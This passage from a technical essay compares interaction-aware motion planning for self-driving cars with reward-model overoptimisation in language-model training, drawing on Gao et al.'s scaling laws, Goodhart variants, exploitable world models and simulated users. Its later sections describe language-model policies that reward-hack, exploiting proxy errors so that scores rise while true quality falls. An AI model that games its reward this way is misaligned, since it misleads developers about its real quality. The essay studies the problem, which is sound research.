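Branching model predictive control builds the same idea into an ordinary planner by listing the possible responses explicitly. Oliveira, Nair and Wahlberg (2023), in *Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control*, use a tree whose trunk lasts until the other driver makes a decision. Each branch then follows one way of driving. The planner searches for the set of speeds with the lowest total cost, where each branch counts in proportion to its probability:

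total cost = Σ P(branch) · cost(branch)

A car can't recognise a driver's decision immediately, so the planner must also keep the car's planned movements identical in every branch for a short time after the branches split. If engineers set this delay too short, the plan will rely on the car turning back before it has any evidence that it should.

In a merge where the other driver might speed up, hold their speed or slow down, the branching planner went ahead if the driver slowed down and behind otherwise. A planner that had to use one plan for all three cases went behind every time.

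The probabilities determine how much weight the planner gives its fallback. Suppose a fast approach to the merge has a penalty of 1 if the driver yields and 11 if the car has to turn back sharply. A slower approach has a penalty of 3 if the driver yields and 5 if not. The planner will choose the fast approach if the predicted chance of a yield is above 75%. If the model predicts 86% and the true chance is 50%, the planner will calculate an average penalty of 2.4 for the fast approach. The true average is 6, compared with 4 for the slower approach. Model optimism has moved into the branch probabilities, where it makes the car's escape rougher than it needed to be.

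In Oliveira and colleagues' intersection example, the planner's own actions change the predicted chance that another driver yields. When that chance was fixed at 50%, the car slowed down to prepare for either response. The researchers then used a formula fitted to the choices of 30 experienced drivers in a simulator, in which drivers are more likely to stop for a car that looks as if it will cross. With this formula, the car sped up, which raised the predicted chance of a yield to 85.6% but meant it would need a more abrupt manoeuvre if the driver didn't stop. This may be sensible if the formula is right. If real drivers respond less to the car's speed than the formula predicts, the car will have approached faster and be less prepared for a driver who doesn't stop. The study reports planned speeds for these cases but no collision rates.

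### Guarding against the responses a forecast allows

A plan can score well on average despite a possible disaster if the model assigns the disaster a low enough probability. A worst-case planner instead has to find a plan that works for every response on a list, however improbable. If the list includes everything a driver could physically do, the car can't merge yet. The driver might accelerate at 3 m/s² and gain 28.5 m in three seconds, so the car would have to wait for a gap longer than 28.5 m.

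The car is less cautious when it guards against fewer possible human actions. Like Tian and colleagues' monitor, the method in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) excludes any action whose forecast probability falls below a threshold. It treats the remaining actions as equally likely. For example, if a driver is 90% likely to brake and 10% likely to hold speed, and both actions pass the threshold, the method treats the two as equally likely. This makes the plan less sensitive to errors in the probabilities, as long as the errors don't move an action across the threshold.

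Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, apply this idea to a robot that influences people. (They count *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction*, published by Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues in 2020, among earlier methods that use forecasts to limit where a person might go.) Their method, SLIDE, treats the interaction as a game in which the robot tries to reach a goal safely and the person tries to prevent it:

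V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min over u_R of max over allowed u_H of V(next state) } }

Here g is positive in a collision, and l is zero or negative once the robot has reached its goal. If V is zero or negative, the robot can reach its goal without a collision, whatever the person does within the allowed set. The robot can therefore try to influence the person only while it still has a safe alternative.

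SLIDE gets the allowed set from a network that predicts several ways the person might move in response to the robot's plan, with a probability for each. It discards the unlikely responses, collects the likely movements within each of the rest, and lets the simulated opponent use any action between the smallest and largest of these. Like *Deception Game*, it also includes the robot's changing belief about the person in the state. Computing this exactly would be impractical, so Pandya and colleagues trained the robot and its opponent against each other. Training took 61 hours, compared with about five for a version that guarded against every possible action.

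They tested SLIDE on two simulated arms, one standing for a person, that reached for mugs and bottles on a table. The simulated person wanted a different type of object from the robot and would switch if both seemed to be after the same type. These are the results of 1,000 trials per method:

| What the robot guards against | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5% | 3.5 s |
| Every possible action | 1.4% | 2.6 s |
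| Responses that a forecast allows, ignoring the robot's plan | 1.5% | 2.5 s |
| Responses that a forecast allows, given the robot's plan (SLIDE) | 1.9% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was clearly faster, and the difference between 14 and 19 collisions in 1,000 trials could easily be due to chance. Full worst-case planning still had collisions because it uses a trained approximation of the game, so none of these methods strictly guarantees safety.

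Pandya and colleagues also tested the robot with people whose behaviour was missing from the network's training data. With a stubborn person, who never changed goals, the collision rate was 1.8%. The robot tried to make the person switch, then backed off and chose another object. This worked because the forecast still gave enough probability to the person keeping the same goal. With a person who always went for whatever the robot seemed to want, the rate roughly doubled to 3.8%, because some of these movements were outside the allowed set.

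In the merge, excluding a possible response is more dangerous because the car has less room to recover. Suppose the list contains only drivers who brake at 1.5 m/s² or more after half a second. Even the driver who brakes most gently would get no closer than about 1.2 m, so the merge counts as safe. Because the list leaves out a driver who doesn't brake, the car isn't required to be able to abort the merge. If the list also included a driver who holds speed, the car could still drift towards the line but couldn't cross it until the driver had slowed.

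The threshold is a poor safeguard if the forecast is based on merges that drivers chose to make but is used for merges the robot forces. SLIDE's network takes in two seconds of the robot's planned path at once. If engineers trained such a network on recordings of careful drivers, who nearly always wait for a yield before merging, it might give a refusal a probability of 1% when half of drivers would refuse. A 2% threshold would then remove refusal, the most important response, from the list. Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to full worst-case planning when forecasts prove unreliable, much as Tian and colleagues' monitor does.

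### Setting a margin from past errors

Conformal prediction sets a safety margin without relying on the forecast's own probabilities. Engineers record how far each of N earlier forecasts was from what people actually did, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. To cover a new case with probability 1 − α, they use the error in position

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 recorded cases and α at 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. The planner adds this margin to the safe distance it usually keeps from the predicted path. The method works however bad the forecasts are, because bad forecasts produce wide margins. But it requires the new case to come from the same source as the recorded ones.

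That requirement fails when people respond to a change in the car's plan. Suppose engineers measure forecast errors while their car stays in its lane, find that 90% are within 1 m, and then let the planner use this margin for merges. In the example, the predicted distance at the end is 3.25 m, so the merge passes the check. But a driver who doesn't brake would be 6.25 m further forward than predicted.

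Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The plan depends on the margin, the margin depends on how people behave, and their behaviour depends on the plan. Their solution is to change the plan gradually. The car starts with a margin wide enough to be safe and repeats its plan many times while engineers measure the forecast errors. The next margin must then satisfy

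new margin ≥ measured error + B · (size of the change in plan)

where B is an upper limit on how far a person's path can shift for each unit of change in the car's actions. The added term covers the worst reaction to a plan that nobody has tried yet.

The new plan also depends on the new margin, so the two have to be solved together. If κ is the most that a person's path can shift for each metre of change in the margin, a shrinking margin becomes

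new margin = (measured error + κ · old margin) / (1 + κ)

If the current margin is 2 m, the measured error is 0.8 m and κ is 0.5, the next margin is 1.2 m. This is 0.4 m more than the measured error, to allow for how people might react to the change in margin.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested this on a simulated pedestrian who moved away from an approaching car, using a forecast that deliberately left out this reaction. They wanted the pedestrian to stay within the margin in 90% of cases and ran each plan 1,000 times. Their method met the target and settled on a margin of about 0.78 m. When the margin was set only once, at the start, the share of pedestrians within it fell almost to zero. When it was reset each time the plan changed, but without the extra term, that share also fell close to zero at first, then recovered once the plan stopped changing. Pedestrians outside the margin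 were not necessarily hit, because they were moving out of the car's way. In a second test, with six simulated quadcopters, none of the methods caused a collision, because the other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also measure errors, change the margin and measure again, but they start with no margin and smooth each change. They simulated vehicles crossing a small open area and counted a run as a success if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision:

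| Margins | Two vehicles: collisions | Two vehicles: success | Three vehicles: collisions | Three vehicles: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 57.0% | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Set once | 0% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Reset repeatedly | 0.5% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Reset repeatedly, with the forecasting network retrained | 1.5% | 97.0% | 0% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, the margins set once were too wide. Only 0.3% of positions fell outside them, when the target allowed 15%, and some vehicles got stuck facing each other. With three vehicles, all of which used margins set by the same procedure, 40.4% of positions fell outside, four times the 10% target. Engineers can't correct for interaction just by widening the margins, because the procedure can make them either too wide or too narrow. Repeating the measurement may not produce stable margins either. With three vehicles and no retraining,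 the margins started changing again when Binny and Dixit ran the process longer.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) widens safety margins to allow for a limited difference between the calibration data and the real setting, including changes in how road users affect one another. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) calculates a cautious lower limit on the smallest gap between the car and other road users along a candidate path, under assumptions that link the calibration data to new situations. Such limits can fail more often when a planner chooses among many paths. If each of ten paths has a separate limit that holds 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten limits hold together only about 35% of the time. The planner may well choose a path whose limit is wrong, so engineers have to calibrate for the choice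 as well as for each path.

These guarantees are even harder to meet when merging. A driver may yield at one gap but refuse at a slightly smaller one, so a tiny change in the plan can shift the driver's path by several metres. The limit B would then be huge and κ large, but the margins are guaranteed to settle only if κ is below 1/3. A 90% guarantee is also far too weak for traffic. To limit misses to one in 100,000, engineers would need at least 99,999 recorded merges made under the same plan.

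Even a valid margin works poorly when some drivers brake and others don't. If 5% of drivers don't brake, a 90% margin can fail to cover any of them, and the car will drive into their path. If 20% don't brake, the margin has to grow to about 6.25 m, which is more than the predicted distance between the cars, so the car won't merge even when the driver would have yielded. A contingency plan avoids this tradeoff by letting the car respond to the driver it actually meets.

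### Penalising uncertainty and unfamiliar plans

A simpler safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the score of any plan whose outcome the model can't predict well:

adjusted score = predicted score − λ · uncertainty

Suppose the model predicts braking of 1.6 m/s² in a familiar merge, with a typical error of 0.5 m/s², and 2.7 m/s² in an unfamiliar one, with a typical error of 1.5 m/s². If the planner subtracts one typical error from each prediction, it still chooses the unfamiliar merge, at 1.2 m/s² versus 1.1 m/s². If it subtracts two, it chooses the familiar merge, at 0.6 m/s² versus −0.3 m/s². Engineers have to choose this multiple, λ, and a value large enough to stop the planner from exploiting the model may also rule out most useful merges.

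Another way is to limit the plans the search can consider. Heiker, Quan and Falcone (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles via Estimated HMMs*, learn a small set of joint decisions from traffic, such as one driver passing while another yields, with a typical range of acceleration for each driver. Their planner keeps the automated car within the model's range for its role, which stops it from trying actions for which the model's predictions about other drivers no longer hold. In simulated intersections, the planner found an action that satisfied all its constraints in 93% of runs, against 77% for planners that ignored interaction. Such an action could still be unsafe, because the constraints cover only the most probable futures.

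A car can stay close to familiar plans without being slow. INTERACT, which keeps each refined plan close to the outline used for its forecast, set a new record on the nuPlan benchmark. Distelzweig and colleagues report that its gains were largest in interactive scenes. Before INTERACT, the best nuPlan planners that considered other road users assumed that those road users moved at constant velocities.

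Neither kind of penalty necessarily prevents the bad merge. Human drivers often move into a 12 m gap after the driver behind has started to fall back, so the manoeuvre looks familiar even if the automated car doesn't wait for this to happen. The network's uncertainty may also be low because it was trained on hundreds of such merges that ended well, and a penalty for uncertainty only helps if uncertainty is high where the predictions are wrong.

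### Testing the driver before committing

Mustafa and colleagues' planner reduces uncertainty by making the other driver reveal what they will do. It has no separate reward for gathering information. Its collision penalty for each candidate plan is

w₁ · P + w₂ · (1 if P is above a limit, otherwise 0)

where P is the chance of a collision across its forecasts. If the forecasts are split between yielding and not yielding, some of them put the other car in the way, which raises P. A plan that brings the driver's answer out early makes the later forecasts agree, so it can score better than a plan that leaves the question open. The planner therefore sometimes drifts towards the line before it commits.

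In the merge, the car would drift over and the planner would update its forecasts. If the driver didn't slow down, "doesn't yield" would become the dominant forecast, P would rise and the car would stay in its lane. Mustafa and colleagues show this with an uncooperative driver on an on-ramp, where the car waited and merged later. They also tested a left turn across dense oncoming traffic. In 20 runs, their planner never collided and got stuck once. The four planners they compared it with collided in 5% to 10% of runs and got stuck in 10% to 30%.

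The planner still depends on the model it is testing. To save time, it samples only the most likely next movements at each step, so its forecasts may never include an unusual refusal to yield. It also uses the same model to predict how the driver will respond to a probe. If the model is too optimistic about how drivers respond to assertive moves, a more assertive probe will seem to produce a clear yield, which lowers the estimated risk. The search could then favour a bolder probe, just as it would favour a bolder merge. The driver's actual response corrects this error only if the probe is safe when the driver doesn't react.

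Probing also shifts some of the effort onto other people. A driver may brake hard when a car drifts over, and the planner will count this as a successful test. Mustafa and colleagues measured speed, time, distance, collisions and deadlocks, but not how hard the other cars had to brake.

### What caution costs

Applied to the merge, the methods give up different things:

| Method | What happens when the driver doesn't brake | Cost when the driver would have braked | When it fails |
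|---|---|---|---|
| Guard against every possible response | The car doesn't merge | It waits for a gap of more than 28.5 m | The driver exceeds the assumed physical limits |
| Contingency plan | The car drifts over, then turns back after 1.5 s | A slower approach | The refusal shows only after the car has crossed the line |
| Worst case within the forecast | The car turns back, if the forecast allows for a refusal | Some waiting, because an unlikely refusal counts as much as a likely one | The forecast excludes a refusal |
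| Conformal margin | The car stays out, if the margin covers a refusal | It stays out then too | People respond differently to the new plan |
| Penalty for uncertain or unfamiliar plans | The car stays out, if the model is uncertain | It misses unusual merges that would have worked | The model is confident and wrong |
| Probing | The car drifts over and stays out when the forecast changes | The other driver may have to react to the probe | The probe leaves no way back, or the model drops the refusal |

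Waiting can also be dangerous, because another vehicle can hit a car that brakes needlessly, as a motorcycle hit the Zoox test car. On a busy road, a planner that guards against every possible response may never find a gap. This is the frozen robot problem that influence-aware planning was meant to solve.

A planner could combine these methods by requiring each continuation of a contingency plan to be safe against every response whose forecast probability exceeds a low threshold, and using probabilities only to choose among the plans that pass. The car could then favor a plan that works best if the driver yields, as long as the plan is still safe if the driver doesn't. In the 12 m merge, the car would stay behind the line until the driver had visibly slowed.

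The car must also have room to move back. If its own lane is about to end, moving back into it is safe only if the car can stop before the end of the lane. Stopping from 15 m/s with comfortable braking of 3 m/s² takes 37.5 m, so the car has to begin testing the other driver's response well before it is that close to the end.

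## How close is the parallel with over-optimising a reward model?

Developers of language models run into a similar problem when they train a model to give answers that people like. They can't ask a person to judge every answer the model produces during training, so they train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements. They then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores. This favours good answers, but also answers that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Reward-model overoptimisation happens when training raises the predicted score so far that the actual quality of the answers falls.

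Unlike a car's planner, which mispredicts what a person will do, a reward model mispredicts what a person will value. Both errors can occur at once in language models trained on conversations with simulated users.

### From human judgements to a reward model

People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and developers fit it so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible under this formula:

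P(A preferred to B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(r(A) − r(B)) ) )

This is the noisily rational model with two options and β = 1, so an answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons. Sadigh inferred a driver's reward from recorded driving in much the same way.

Developers then train the language model, called the policy, against these scores. In the account in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from moving too far from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this training. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of

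log( new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer )

If the policy gives each of its answers twice the probability it had before, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

Best-of-n sampling is simpler and leaves the language model unchanged. It generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, much as some planners sample candidate plans and keep the best. The KL divergence is then log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

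### How far the score can rise before quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the reference experiment at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality would have taken far too many human judgements, so they replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded its proxy and gold scores.

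The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β·log d)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β how quickly further optimisation undoes it. (This β has nothing to do with a driver's rationality.) For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gains would be:

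| Answers compared | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

In this example, picking the best of 60,000 answers gives a worse result than picking the best of ten. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

Larger proxies allowed a higher gold score, and α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so a larger proxy helped mainly by reducing β. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than guessing.

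Making the policy larger had less effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues describe this gap as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward, so it measures model optimism. They compared only two policy sizes, though, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites other work in which more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones.

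### Four ways for a measure to fail

The experiment is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues discuss their results using four versions of the law distinguished by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Each has a counterpart in merging:

| Version | What goes wrong | Counterpart in a merge |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects favourable noise | The planner picks the merge with the luckiest forecast, as in the optimiser's curse |
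| Extremal | The measure stops tracking the goal in unusual cases | The planner picks a cut-in much closer than any in the data |
| Causal | The measure and the goal occur together, but raising one doesn't raise the other | Cars in recordings move over after a yield, so moving over seems to produce one |
| Adversarial | Other people benefit from manipulating the measure | Drivers learn what makes the car back off and do it on purpose |

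Favourable noise can't by itself explain why the gold score fell. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the gold score's variance. Each extra point of proxy score then adds 0.75 points to the gold score on average. The proxy exaggerates the gain, but more optimisation never lowers the expected gold score. Since the gold score did fall, the proxies' errors must have had some other structure, such as getting larger on unusual answers.

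The same reasoning applies to a car. If its forecasts contain only independent noise of equal size, a wider search makes the chosen merges fall further short of their forecasts, but doesn't make them worse on average. They get worse only if the search reaches plans for which the errors are larger or biased.

### What later studies changed

Some newer training methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when another language model judges quality. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem, because the policy still learns from a limited set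 of judgements.

How far developers can safely optimise depends on how many judgements they have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a simplified problem in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. They proved that the average gain can't exceed

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

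where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the limit.

Because of the logarithm, extra data has surprisingly little effect. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only about 40%. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies about 0.7 more KL divergence, roughly the amount added by doubling n in best-of-n sampling.

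Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and log M explained 99.0%, so that test barely distinguishes them. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. They used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled answers, but left tests with human judgements and trained policies to future work.

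A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to the quality of the policy it will produce. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories. But when they used each judge to train a story-writing policy, the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

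With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy reached a gold rating of 803 on the Elo scale used in chess, then fell to 501. A gap that large means the peak version would beat the later one in about 85% of comparisons. With an untrained and much less accurate judge of the same size, the policy was at 542 after the same number of steps. Some half-trained judges also produced better policies than fully trained ones.

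Lutter and colleagues also found that, in simulated robots, models with lower average error could lead to worse plans. Raychev and colleagues can't tell whether the reasoning itself was to blame, because they trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. Their gold model was also learned, and agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. A smaller follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Using a larger judge generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

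### When a wrong model ranks plans backwards

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal connection between the two problems. It deals with transition models, which give the probability of each next state from the present state and action. For a car, the human model is part of the transition model. Write J(π) for the average total reward of a policy π under the true transition model, and J′(π) for the average under the learned one. The two models are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ for which

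J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π)

In the example of the car behind an obstacle, the learned model scored pulling out quickly at 2.9 and waiting at 0. The true scores were −16 and 0, so the learned and true models ranked the two plans in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues had defined reward hacking in 2022 as the same kind of reversal, but between two reward functions instead of two transition models.

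Every case of exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking. If the learned model ranks a bad plan above a good one, we can keep the true transition model and define a new reward that scores each state-action pair by how much more often the bad plan visits it than the good plan does. The bad plan must then score higher under the new reward, though it still scores lower under the true one.

The parallel is fairly weak. The invented reward reproduces only one mistaken preference, not the learned model's scores for every plan, and someone has to know the bad plan in advance to construct the reward.

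The reverse isn't always possible. Suppose the true reward is higher when a car steers gently and a mistaken one is higher when it steers sharply, whatever other drivers do. The mistaken reward reverses the true ranking of "always steer gently" and "always steer sharply", but no error about other drivers could do that, because their behaviour doesn't affect the true reward.

Exploitation is nearly unavoidable when the policy can vary freely. The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, two transition models are always exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same score.

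The proof compares the directions in which the two models' scores rise fastest. If the directions differ at some policy, there is a small change to it that raises one model's score and lowers the other's. The policies before and after that change form the exploitable pair. If the directions agree everywhere, the models rank all policies alike. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem. The earlier theorem by Skalse and colleagues about rewards follows as a special case.

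This theorem doesn't apply directly to a planner that scores 10 to 30 candidate paths, because its set of choices is finite. For a finite set of policies, under mild conditions, there is always some imperfect but useful reward that avoids hacking, but no equivalent guarantee exists for transition models.

### How far ahead an imperfect model is safe

An exploitable pair may differ by a trivial amount. The paper therefore defines a weaker condition, in which each model must prefer its own choice by more than a tolerance ε. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, this can't happen as long as the planning horizon is no longer than

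H = ½ · [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

The model error δ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of next states. If a planner counts each step's reward γ times as much as the one before, with γ less than 1, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is the planner's effective horizon in steps, and H is an upper limit on it.

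With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the expression under the root is 0 + 400, so H = ½ · (2 + 20) = 11 steps. A simpler rule, √(ε/δ), gives 10.

| Model error δ | Exact safe horizon, ε = 1 | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 32.6 steps | 31.6 steps |
| 0.01 | 11.0 steps | 10.0 steps |
| 0.1 | 4.2 steps | 3.2 steps |
| 0.45 | 2.5 steps | 1.5 steps |

Making a model ten times as accurate therefore lets the planner look only about three times as far ahead. With half-second steps, 11 steps cover 5.5 seconds, about as long as a merge takes to plan. But an error of 0.01 means that no forecast of any driver's next half-second is off by more than one percentage point, even in rare situations. With an error of 0.45, the gap between the 95% and 50% forecasts of a yield in the two-step merge, the planner can look only 2.5 steps ahead.

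The tolerance also poses a problem for driving, because the collision penalty makes up most of the range of rewards. Suppose the reward for one step runs from −100 for a collision to 5 for good progress. When rewards are rescaled to between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 1 equals 105 of the original points, which is more than the penalty for a collision. If engineers tolerate an inversion of only 5 points, the safe horizon at δ = 0.01 falls from 11 steps to 2.8.

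The formula is a worst-case limit, so beyond it some pairs of models are exploitable by more than the tolerance, but many others aren't. It also assumes a finite number of states and actions, whereas cars have continuous positions and speeds. Most importantly for driving, it assumes that people's response rule stays fixed, so the same state and action always lead to the same probabilities. Drivers who learn a car's habits break this assumption, unless the state includes what they have learned. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that a policy based on past behaviour can fail when people adapt to the policy.

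### Do the same remedies work?

Developers of reward models and of planners have tried several of the same remedies, such as training an ensemble of models and distrusting answers on which they disagree. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists ensembles among the practical ways to reduce overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, and Lutter and colleagues found much the same for simulated robots. An ensemble can't flag an error that all its members share. Five networks trained on recordings of careful merges may all confidently predict that another driver will yield, and five reward models may all score long answers more highly because the people who judged the training examples preferred them.

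A penalty for moving away from familiar behaviour had quite different effects in the two fields. The penalty kept Boney and colleagues' planner from failing completely in Half-cheetah. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score for the same KL divergence but no higher gold score. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it sooner, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

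Part of the difference may come from what the penalties measure. Boney and colleagues penalised plans that looked unlike past experience, where the model was likely to be wrong. KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed, whether or not the reward model is wrong about the new answers. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while KL divergence stays small.

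Early stopping works only if someone knows when true quality peaks. A developer can find out by having people rate answers at intervals during training. A car's engineers could likewise limit how many plans the search compares, but Younger's planners mostly did better with more search.

Fresh human judgements address the cause most directly. Developers can have people compare the policy's latest answers, including those the reward model overrates, and then retrain the reward model on those comparisons. A person can usually read a bad answer without being harmed, but a car can't safely try an overrated merge in traffic.

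### Where the parallel breaks down

A self-driving car gets evidence within seconds about whether its forecast was right, sometimes early enough to change course. When a policy is trained against a reward model, the error may stay hidden until training ends, because the score that developers watch comes from the faulty model itself. Raychev and colleagues could see their policy's rating fall from 803 to 501 only because they had a second judge rate it.

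A car's designers can also define the worst outcome without asking anyone's opinion. Two cars collide if their outlines overlap, so engineers can compute an unsafe set and keep the planner out of it, however high a plan's predicted score. Nobody can write a comparable test for a dull story or misleading advice. Some language-model tasks do have one, such as writing a program that must pass a set of checks. Raychev and colleagues chose creative writing because it has no such test.

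A fixed reward model gives an answer the same score however often the policy exploits it, but people on the road respond to the car. A driver who brakes hard can prevent a crash and, in doing so, hide the planner's mistake. Drivers' habits can also change until the planner's model of them is no longer accurate.

Planning and reinforcement learning also differ in what it takes to correct an error in the model. A planner searches again at every step, so once engineers replace a faulty human model, the next plan no longer depends on it. Reinforcement learning builds the behaviour it finds into the policy, so correcting the reward model has no effect until developers retrain the policy. Best-of-n sampling is closer to planning in this respect, because it uses the reward model to choose each output and leaves the policy unchanged.

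### When the user is a model too

Language models increasingly hold long conversations in which a user supplies missing details, changes their mind or objects to a mistake. Hiring people for millions of practice conversations would be expensive, so developers have another language model play the user. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes how these simulated users, first used to test AI agents, are coming to be used to train them. During training, the simulated user is the human model, because it determines what happens after each reply. Often another learned model scores the conversation, so the assistant can benefit from errors in both.

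The most direct evidence on transfer to people comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant with 3 billion parameters, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a general-purpose language model told to play a user. Another was the same model, further trained on real users' messages from a large collection of conversations. Two other language models scored each practice conversation, which lasted up to five turns.

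In a separate study, 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn:

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the user trained on real messages | Wins against the original assistant, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the user based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

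Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people found the trained assistant no better than the original. A developer who tested the two trained assistants only with the role-playing user would have seen almost no difference between them. The judges alone can't explain the failure, because the same judges helped to train the other assistant, which people preferred.

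Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to distribution shift: role-playing models are cooperative and predictable, so the assistant was never trained with users who withhold information or express themselves badly. This failure differs somewhat from the one Gao and colleagues found, in which the policies' gold scores eventually fell. Suh and colleagues' assistant got no worse with people, but most of its apparent improvement didn't carry over to them. Using a larger role-playing model as the user didn't significantly help, but using a larger model trained on real messages did.

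Simulated users can be too favourable in both their behaviour and their ratings of the result. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users work through the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. In one comparison, 49% of GPT-4o's turns were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulated users tended to give all the details at the start and rarely expressed anger when the agent made a mistake.

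When Zhou and colleagues had the model GPT-5.1 rate conversations that people had already rated, its overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale. An agent trained on those responses and ratings would therefore find its task easier, and its ratings higher, than it would with real people. But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. Agents also had less success with four simulators designed specifically to imitate people than with real users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions.

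Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulation both underestimated and overestimated an agent's success with real users. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded only 39% of the time. Part of the first gap may be a selection effect, because the team picked the hardest tasks by their results in only five simulated runs, and the agent may have failed some of them through bad luck. The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%).

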